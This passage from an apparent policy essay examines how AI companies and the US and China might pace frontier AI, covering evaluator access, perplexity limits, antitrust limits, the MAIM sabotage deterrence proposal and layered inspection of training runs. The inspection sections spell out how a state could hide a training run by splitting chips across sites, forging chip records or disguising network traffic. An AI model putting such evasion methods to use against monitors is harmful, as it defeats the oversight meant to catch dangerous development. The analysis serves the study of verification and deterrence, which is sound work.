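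METR has more freedom to publish than some other evaluators. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and don't need approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. METR is in the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first, although Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later. If a company can block bad news, a suspicious rival can't treat the absence of bad news as proof that there is none.

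The companies and evaluators also argued about publication rights. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The conflict is real, because details that show how dangerous a model might be can also help a competitor build it. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company removes only one source of bias.

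The team of six may also be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that whatever it doesn't reach will go unreviewed. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

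In the four-member stag hunt from the first section, a member should cooperate only if it gives each of the others at least a 67% chance of cooperating. Suppose it starts at 60%, and an evaluator then gives one of the others a clean report. If the evaluator would catch 80% of cheats and wrongly flag 5% of honest members, the report raises that member's chance to 88%. If the evaluator is overstretched and would catch only 20% of cheats, the report raises it only to 64%, so even an accurate report would be too weak to hold the coalition together.

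Krell's criticism applies most to a general audit. Under a pacing agreement, evaluators might have to answer a narrower question, such as whether a company has started a particular training run. Six people with access to the right records could probably answer that. If the same organisation had teams in every company, it could tell each company whether the others were keeping the terms and pass on nothing else. Like the "oracle" in the previous section, it would need everyone's trust.

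### OpenAI's proposed measure

Evaluators need something to measure, and Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a candidate in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time.

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. Developers usually report its logarithm. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the correct token (a word or part of a word) at position i in a test text of N tokens, then

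log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of 37%. A score of 0.76, at which Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, corresponds to 47%. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

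Pachocki wants developers to commit to shared limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that they won't cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, perhaps faster than monitoring improves. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date.

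Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. A limit on computing power might seem simpler, and data centres are at least visible, but the limit would miss these gains. Tenobrus, a METR employee posting in a personal capacity, made this point. Mowshowitz collects this and other reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He agrees that perplexity is a useful measure but points out how much it misses.

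The largest omission is progress made after pretraining. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length before they answer. If the companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's score, they could have made nearly all of that progress without breaking the agreement. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists weaknesses that Pachocki conceded, including this one. He also warned that nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and that near it a small improvement may bring a large jump in intelligence.

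Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with logarithms that add up to −900. If the passage is split into 1,000 tokens for one model and 900 for the other, their scores are 0.90 and 1.00. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by the number of bytes of text instead, which removes the difference. He also published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model. It can be compared directly with OpenAI's scores because Microsoft splits text the same way and OpenAI let it use the same test passages. Other companies don't have access to those passages.

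Readers still have to trust the company that publishes a score. Under a limit, a company that cheated would want to look weaker than it was, and could report the score of last year's model while training a better one. To detect this, an evaluator would have to know which models existed and run the test itself on text no company had seen in advance.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Openness may not always calm rivals. A company has less reason to fear a pause if it learns it is level with the others, but it may decide that it can't risk stopping if it learns it is far behind.

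OpenAI's disclosure also put pressure on Anthropic. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores, and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspected that equivalent numbers were already in the unredacted version of METR's report. Mowshowitz suggested an innocent explanation for Anthropic's silence. The company had just sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive quiet period until 14 December. If it published the scores, shareholders might ask in court why they were not in the prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors. A rival that took the silence as a sign of cheating might be reacting to a false alarm caused by securities law.

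### The delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test and audit the models.
3. Evaluators must have employee-like access to the companies.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people.
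5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

The speed limit would make each frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Anthropic has voluntarily begun waiting 14 days, with an exemption for work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. If rivals are about three months apart, six weeks is nearly half of a typical lead.

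The delay looks like one of Kydd's reassuring gestures, a sacrifice too great for a hostile party to make. It would have to be both visible and a real sacrifice to reassure anyone, and Tech Trenches disputes both. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day that training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Some funds had to buy them that day because a stock index was adding the company, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it gives little reason to think they saw it as a heavy loss.

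METR's team was already inside Anthropic and could confirm when the run began if its access extends to training schedules, so Tech Trenches goes too far in claiming that nobody else can audit the dates. Anthropic had also told investors in its prospectus on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month, to protect the model from theft. A company can be sued for a false statement in a prospectus, which makes this more credible than an essay. The decision to delay was therefore more than a month old when Amodei presented it as a concession. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz notes. A rival that read both the essay and the prospectus would have good reason to believe in this delay but little reason to count on another.

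Release dates wouldn't have been a reliable guide to a developer's progress either. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. During those four months, rivals could have wrongly concluded from the lack of a release that Anthropic had nothing new.

Amodei also relies on reputation, arguing that safe practices spread because companies compete for staff. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Recruits can reward only the practices they hear about. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also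 objects that a company that tries to lead on safety by leading on capabilities draws its rivals into both races.

In a review published two days after the essay, Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with wanting to pace development too, and the two companies' proposals overlap. Both would stop developers from passing a threshold until safety work had caught up. But Pachocki asked developers to commit themselves, while Amodei asked for a law. The companies also differ on how to measure progress. Anthropic prefers capability tests to a perplexity score, though Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a specific test. OpenAI's support is more informative because it did not simply follow Anthropic's lead, but two companies that measure progress differently could each believe that the other had passed the threshold.

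### What each promise lets a rival see

| Promise | What rivals can see | What they can't see | A check that would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will not pause without a significant lead | Releases and public test results | Unreleased models, so the true size of the lead | The same tests on every company's unreleased models |
| Anthropic and OpenAI will admit evaluators | Which evaluators they admit and what those publish | Redacted findings and areas nobody reviewed | The same access and publication rights in every company |
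| Signatories of the accord will adopt internal controls | Announcements and the hiring of auditors | Whether the controls work | Published audits by auditors the companies didn't choose |
| OpenAI publishes perplexity scores | The scores | Which models OpenAI left out, and progress after pretraining | An evaluator that lists all models and runs the tests |
| Anthropic delays pretraining until January | The announcement and, much later, a release | When training starts | Evaluators' access to records of computer use |
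| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next | Almost nothing | What its researchers use the model for | Logs of internal use, with a rule for what counts as safety work |

The last promise is the hardest to check, because people could dispute whether it was kept even if they had complete logs. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it may also make the model more useful for building its successor. An evaluator would have to judge the purpose of each project, and an honest company and a suspicious rival could easily disagree. Anthropic currently decides which projects count as safety work.

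The training delay should be much easier to check. A large pretraining run has a clear start and occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so it leaves records. An evaluator could check these without understanding the model, but doing so would reveal computing and training information, which Anthropic classes as commercially sensitive.

### Why competitors can't simply inspect each other

The railway cartel could monitor its members' traffic legally because it predated the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. US courts normally condemn a bare agreement to limit output without asking whether it did harm. Rival companies would be uncomfortably close to doing what the railways did if they agreed how fast to improve their products, monitored one another and punished whoever went too fast.

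Good intentions may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that Congress had chosen competition, and that a court could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who argued that a race was too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

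Monitoring creates a further problem, because exchanging information can break the law even without an explicit agreement on prices or output. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes that had given one another their latest prices on request. Sending the information through a third party doesn't necessarily help, since courts can treat a go-between that coordinates competitors as part of a conspiracy. Informal encouragement from officials may not help either, since the Court held in the *Socony-Vacuum* oil case (1940) that tacit government approval gave companies no immunity. Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses, so even a moderate chance of losing is expensive.

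*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports real concern inside frontier AI companies that working together would attract antitrust scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic's request that regulators explain what safety coordination the law permits. In his September essay, Amodei calls some of the most useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support.

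Companies can tell one another about a dangerous behaviour they have found in a model, or agree on how to test for it, without limiting what anybody sells. Cooperation is riskier when they exchange training schedules, computing plans and release dates, but those are the facts a suspicious member would most need to tell whether another was cheating.

A company can reduce its antitrust risk by slowing down on its own, as Anthropic did, because a decision made alone is not an agreement. Publishing a score, as OpenAI did, is less suspect than passing it privately to competitors. If Congress required every company to slow down, the limit would come from the law instead of a private agreement, and evaluators could enforce it. The common limits that Pachocki wants developers to accept are harder to defend, since agreeing on them is the whole purpose. OpenAI has presented discussion of perplexity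 as a way to further the accord's aims, but a voluntary accord doesn't change antitrust law.

The obstacle affects trust even if no court rules on it. A company that refuses to show a rival its training records may be hiding something, or its lawyers may have told it to refuse. Clear guidance from regulators would remove the second explanation, so the other companies could infer more from a refusal.

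### Fear, commercial interest and disagreement

No company appears to have withdrawn from a pacing pledge because it suspected another of cheating. This is weak evidence of the pledges' strength, because at the start of December most were less than three months old, the accord's first date had not arrived, and nobody had agreed to a common limit on training.

Anthropic's February change comes closest to a precautionary withdrawal, because Anthropic dropped an unconditional promise on the assumption that competitors might not stop. But it accused nobody of bad faith, and its rivals had not broken any shared terms. A company that cared only about keeping its customers would have had the same reason to make the change. Musk said he agreed with Amodei, but he also predicted that research won't slow. If the companies believe that prediction, each will think the others less likely to cooperate.

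Other objections don't depend on suspicion, so better monitoring would not change them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins." Google DeepMind researchers observed that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. The disputes over redactions are mostly commercial, because a company would want to protect its trade secrets even from rivals it trusted completely.

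Much of the open suspicion has come from outside the companies and concerns motives rather than cheating. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A common slowdown would tend to preserve the companies' existing order. A rival that was behind might therefore resist it without suspecting that Anthropic would cheat, because an agreement that everyone kept would still suit Anthropic better.

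The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, went further and called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance, as Alberto reports. The essays give a Chinese reader some grounds for this view. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He says these measures make it safe for democracies to slow down. To Beijing, they look much like the measures of a country that wants to stay ahead permanently. An evaluator in Anthropic's offices could confirm that a training run had started late, but not what the United States would do with its lead.

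## The United States and China: threatened sabotage or mutual inspection

AI companies that suspect one another of cheating on a slowdown can speed up again, and governments can also attack. The United States and China have spies, hackers and missiles, and no higher authority to settle their disputes, so each has to decide what it would do if it believed the other was secretly building an AI system powerful enough to dominate it. One proposal is to threaten to sabotage any such project. Another is to let each side inspect the other's chips and data centres, so that neither has to guess what the other is building.

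### How the threat of sabotage would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, made the case for sabotage and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their argument has four steps:

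1. A state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would threaten its rivals' survival. If it kept control, it could overpower them, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger.
2. Its rivals would therefore try to stop the project before it was finished.
3. They would probably succeed. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars, and be open to sabotage during construction.
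4. Every state can foresee all this, so none makes the attempt.

A state would escalate only as needed. It would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, for instance by having hackers or insiders corrupt training data so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or the power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, although Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. The last resort would be a wider conflict.

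Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. Their plan needs less trust because a state can hold back even if it expects its rival to cheat, as long as it is confident that it could find and sabotage the rival's project. In the stag hunt of the first section, this is like raising the payoff for cooperating when the other player does not, which lowers the trust threshold.

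Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to stay stable without deliberate measures. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres far from cities.

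### Whether a state could tell what to attack

Schelling, in his later work on deterrence, pointed out that a threat to shoot anyone who takes another step works only if people believe they will be safe if they stop. Sabotage has the same problem. Let g be the chance that a state's rival attacks if the state makes a bid for dominance, and f the chance that it attacks by mistake if the state doesn't. A successful bid is worth G, and being attacked costs H. If an attack always stops the bid, holding back is the better choice when

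(g − f) × H > (1 − g) × G

Suppose the rival would attack 60% of real bids. If it would also attack an innocent state 5% of the time, the threat deters a bid as long as the harm from being attacked is at least 0.73 times the value of a successful bid. If it would attack an innocent state 40% of the time, the harm has to be at least twice that value. If it would attack innocent and guilty states equally often, no threat is severe enough, because holding back doesn't make a state any safer.

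Much depends on how well a state can see what its rival is doing. A data centre that serves millions of customers uses much the same chips as one that trains a dangerous model. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies watching chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in methods, or notice it too late. He also argued that more aggressive spying could itself cause a crisis.

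Hendrycks and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They think most AI companies are easy to spy on, since a single unknown flaw in the workplace chat program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough. They also hope states will use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that states needn't rely on spying. Their point about spying is strongest for ordinary companies, because a government that meant to dominate its rivals would probably move the work somewhere more secure. The most important projects would then be the hardest to spy on.

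Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter "destabilizing" projects, but it is also unclear when a project becomes destabilizing. The main danger they describe is an "intelligence recursion", much like the recursive self-improvement that Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent. But AI already does some of the work of building its successors, and its share can grow gradually, so two governments could disagree in good faith about when the recursion started.

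### Attacking on suspicion

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk," so on this account even a mistaken belief is enough.

How strong a suspicion must be to justify an attack depends on the attack's cost and its chance of success. Suppose a rival's success would cost a state 100, and the state thinks there is a chance q that a project is dangerous. An attack that costs C and has a chance s of stopping the project is worthwhile when q × s × 100 is more than C. The cost and success figures in this table are invented for illustration.

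| Attack | Cost to the attacker, including retaliation | Chance of stopping the project | Least suspicion that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly interfering with training | 1 | 30% | 3% |
| Openly hacking power or cooling | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Missile strike | 50 | 80% | 63% |

A state needs very little evidence to justify an attack that has few drawbacks for the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend better cyberweapons so that states can avoid using missiles. This would make each attack less destructive, but it would also tempt states to attack on weaker grounds. Higher stakes also lower the level of suspicion needed to justify an attack. If a rival's success would mean a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a missile strike becomes worthwhile at a suspicion of about 6%.

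The possibility of covert sabotage can also create suspicion where there was none. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives saboteurs cover. For the same reason, a developer whose training run fails for ordinary reasons can't easily rule out sabotage. If it blames a rival and retaliates, the rival will see an unprovoked attack. Both sides would be reacting to chance events, like the firms in Green and Porter's cartel, but the consequences would be much worse than a few weeks of low prices.

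RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) and warned that the strategy could lead to conflict. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and mutual destruction gives each side a reason not to strike first, whereas MAIM gives a state a reason to strike before a project is complete and while the evidence is uncertain. The victim could treat the destruction of a data centre on its territory as an act of war, and it would still have its army and nuclear weapons.

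Hendrycks answered critics later that year in an article with Adam Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends deterrence largely by comparing it with the alternatives. Hendrycks and colleagues had dismissed two of these in the 2025 strategy. They argued that states would break any treaty to pause unless it was backed by verification or the threat of force, and that a government project to reach superintelligence first would be visible from space and would frighten rivals into attacking it.

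The case against a centralised American project is good. If the United States gathered its best researchers and a huge number of chips at one desert site, China would have little doubt about the purpose, and the threat of Chinese sabotage might well deter the attempt. The threat is much less useful against a project that looks like a commercial data centre, and it is no use against a state that believes its rival will attack regardless.

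Inspections could help, as Hendrycks and colleagues recognise. In the example, a state with a 10% suspicion would have reason to interfere secretly with its rival's training. An inspector might catch 80% of cheats and wrongly flag 5% of honest projects. A clean report from that inspector would lower the suspicion to about 2%, and sabotage would no longer be worthwhile. But an alarm would raise the suspicion to 64%, just enough to justify a missile strike. A false alarm would then be far more dangerous than it was for the railways, so states that want to combine inspections with threats of sabotage should agree on a further check before anyone acts.

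### What inspectors would have to check

Two studies describe how inspections might work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how to locate AI chips, confirm that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and make sure that a state submits the right model for testing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between declared and undeclared uses of chips. Inspectors have to confirm that a state has described its declared uses truthfully and rule out undeclared uses at both known and hidden data centres.

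Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for their RAND working paper, which proposes six layers of verification. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it does | What could defeat it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own work for confidential analysis | A chip supplier that builds in a secret way around them | Some features are common already, but serious security problems remain |
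| Network taps | Devices read the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | Connections that bypass the taps, or traffic made to look innocent | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but they still have to develop suitable devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the energy a site uses with the declared work, and re-run some of that work themselves | Code and data designed to pass a partial re-run | Needs sensors and a data centre that both sides trust |
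| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff who lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and satellites look for violations | Good security at the site | Already in use, but a state can't easily share its evidence |

The layers that depend on people are therefore the most available now, though the technical layers could eventually be the most precise. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

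Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of research, but think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* went further, arguing that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. The two views are compatible, because a government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres can use simple methods now, while one that keeps them out has to wait for better devices.

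### Following a hidden training run

Suppose a state has declared five data centres with 20,000 AI chips each and promised not to start any large training run. It secretly wants to use 5,000 chips for 90 days, or 10.8 million chip-hours.

Suppose a state wants to hide a training run that needs 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could keep a register of everything its chips do, so that inspectors could check whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. If the state used all 5,000 chips at one site with 20,000 chips, a quarter of the site's capacity would be unaccounted for, and inspectors would notice even if the register were accurate only to within 10%. If it took 1,000 chips from each of five such sites instead, the gap at each would be only 5%, which could be a measurement error. Splitting the run makes training slower and more complicated, but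 researchers are getting better at training models across distant sites.

The chips' own records would show the training run, if inspectors could rely on them. But a state that designed the chips might have left itself a way to alter the records, and Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the secret key from inside a chip could even fake its location. Network taps would have a good chance of detecting the run, because chips exchange much more data when training a model together than when answering customers' questions. The state would have to disguise that traffic or send it through cables the inspectors didn't know about. Power meters are less likely to reveal the run, since the chips would use energy while serving customers too. Inspectors would have to re-run a sample of the declared work and find that it needed fewer chips than the state had claimed.

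A whistleblower is more likely when more people know about the run. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Interviews are also less likely to expose a run that few people know about, although a small team would find it harder to explain what 5,000 chips were doing.

If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of detecting the run, and the layers failed independently, the chance that at least one detected it would be 95%. With only the three layers that depend on people, it would be 78%. But those three might all fail for the same reason. If the team is small, loyal and isolated, the chance of detection could be close to the 40% of a single layer.

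The state could also build a sixth data centre and not declare it. Devices attached to declared chips would not detect it. Scher and Thiergart therefore want inspectors to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. The count would have to be very accurate. If inspectors were tracking a million chips, an error of half a percent would leave 5,000 unaccounted for. States would also need to count the chips they already have, including smuggled ones.

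Even a perfect count would miss some progress. If better methods cut the number of chips needed for the same result to a third each year, a run that takes 9,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years. A limit on the size of a run would therefore have to fall over time, or the state could legally do what it once had to hide. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a technical rule doesn't show that the rule prevents the danger. Pachocki's perplexity limits have the same weakness.

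A state might also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The other side would then not need to prove what the state was hiding. An innocent state with secrets to protect would have good reason to insist on inspections it could safely accept.

### What a missile inspection could leave secret

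The United States and the Soviet Union had to solve a similar problem after they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. It did not ban the SS-25, a Soviet intercontinental missile. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, and the Soviet Union kept making the SS-25 at Votkinsk, the plant that had assembled the SS-20. Each missile travelled in a sealed canister, so an American could reasonably suspect that some canisters labelled SS-25 contained banned missiles.

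The Soviet Union could have removed all doubt by letting Americans take missiles apart, but that would have revealed the design of a weapon it was allowed to keep. Instead, American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and monitored the plant's exits. They could X-ray canisters leaving the plant to check the size of the second stage, which differed between the SS-20 and the SS-25. At bases where SS-25s had replaced SS-20s, inspectors could also measure the neutrons coming through the canister, and the readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Inspectors could confirm that the missile was permitted without learning how its warhead or guidance system worked. Soviet inspectors had a similar post at a plant in Utah.

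The two governments still argued about how much a check should reveal. In March 1990, Soviet officials who objected to how the X-ray scanner was being used sent missiles out of the plant without scanning them. The dispute was about procedure, and the two governments settled it, though an observer might have suspected cheating. By mid-1991, they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles between them.

Some proposed AI checks follow the same approach. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of a small group of chips, for example 128. The chips could still exchange data quickly within the group and answer customers' questions, since text takes up little space. But they couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed to train a model with other groups. An inspector could check the cables without reading any code. Hendrycks and colleagues hope AI systems could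 eventually inspect the code too, and report only whether a site was following the rules.

Both sides would have to trust an AI inspector, which would be hard if either had built it. AI work is also easier to disguise than a missile. The Soviet Union could not give an SS-20 the neutron reading of an SS-25 without removing warheads, but an operator can change what a chip does by running different software. Limits on cables are promising because they restrict what the chips can physically do, so the inspector does not have to trust the software as much.

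Baker and colleagues warn that inspections could also expose sensitive information, slow useful research and concentrate power in whoever runs the system. They suggest inspecting only work that uses thousands of chips and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The approval requirement would also prevent a frightened government from shutting down another's data centres on its own.

### How much the United States would lose by slowing down alone

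The United States would need less verification if it could safely slow down while China didn't. *America First*, a post from August 2026, notes that people usually assume a slowdown needs international coordination because China might otherwise overtake the United States. Later that year, the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that the United States would lose less of its lead than people fear, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones.

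One way to do this is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", borrowed from cycling, because Chinese developers also benefit from published research, stolen secrets and training materials that become cheaper a few months after American companies buy them. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer. It estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

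That estimate builds on work by IFP, an American think tank. According to IFP, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones. Judging by how much computing power has mattered in the past, this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation lets Chinese companies close about half of that gap.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much a one-sided limit on computing power would shorten the American lead. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies halved their computing power and Chinese companies kept theirs, the ratio would fall to 8 and the lead without distillation to about 10 months. If distillation still closed half of that lead, about five months would remain instead of six and a half. Even with a quarter of their computing power, American companies would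 stay about three months ahead. This assumes that the historical relationship would continue to hold and that the change would take effect gradually.

If American companies stopped completely, Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already released, and at their present pace they would catch up with those in about seven months. They would then move ahead of the public American models, though they might slow down with nobody to follow. The calculation therefore supports a slowdown as long as American companies keep advancing, but not a one-sided pause of a year or two.

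ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make American companies wait longer before releasing new models. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or even grow. ChinaTalk points out that this isn't really pacing, because the companies would keep improving their models in private. The rule would also increase suspicion, because China would see fewer American releases and have to guess how far the unreleased models had advanced, which is when the threat of sabotage is most dangerous.

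One objection to the argument is that Chinese developers get more out of each chip because they have had to. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and that efficiency gains spread to American companies too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, is less confident. In a July study of AI testing and safeguards, it called the American lead "far from guaranteed", given how inventive Chinese researchers have been with far less computing power.

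Drafting may also be getting harder. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users seems to have reduced distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around these defences. If the defences work, the American lead should grow, and companies could slow down more without losing it. But holding back releases would then make less difference, because Chinese developers would already be learning little from them. Hiding reasoning gives less protection in programming, where the code and the model's actions stay visible and developers can test the results. Programming is also the skill that contributes most to AI research.

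Some American officials don't want to give up any of the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Unlike the disagreement over estimates of drafting, this one is about what the lead is for, so better figures might not settle it.

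If ChinaTalk is right, the United States needs little trust to begin a modest slowdown, because it would lose only a little if China did not reciprocate. This argument does not reassure China, because it depends on the United States staying ahead and China remaining short of chips. China also has no reason to believe that American companies are slowing down unless it can check.

### The dialogue as of December 2026

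The two governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to inspect each other. On 21 September, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported a proposal for a system that would let the two countries warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said that Washington wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. A few days later, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting in November. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

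By mid-November the incident channel was still not working. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that communication had mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The same article reports that the United States and nine partners had just signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which included joint action against smuggling. A Chinese spokesperson said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

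Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the Chinese government's news agency reported only that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A rule about who makes a military decision would be especially hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

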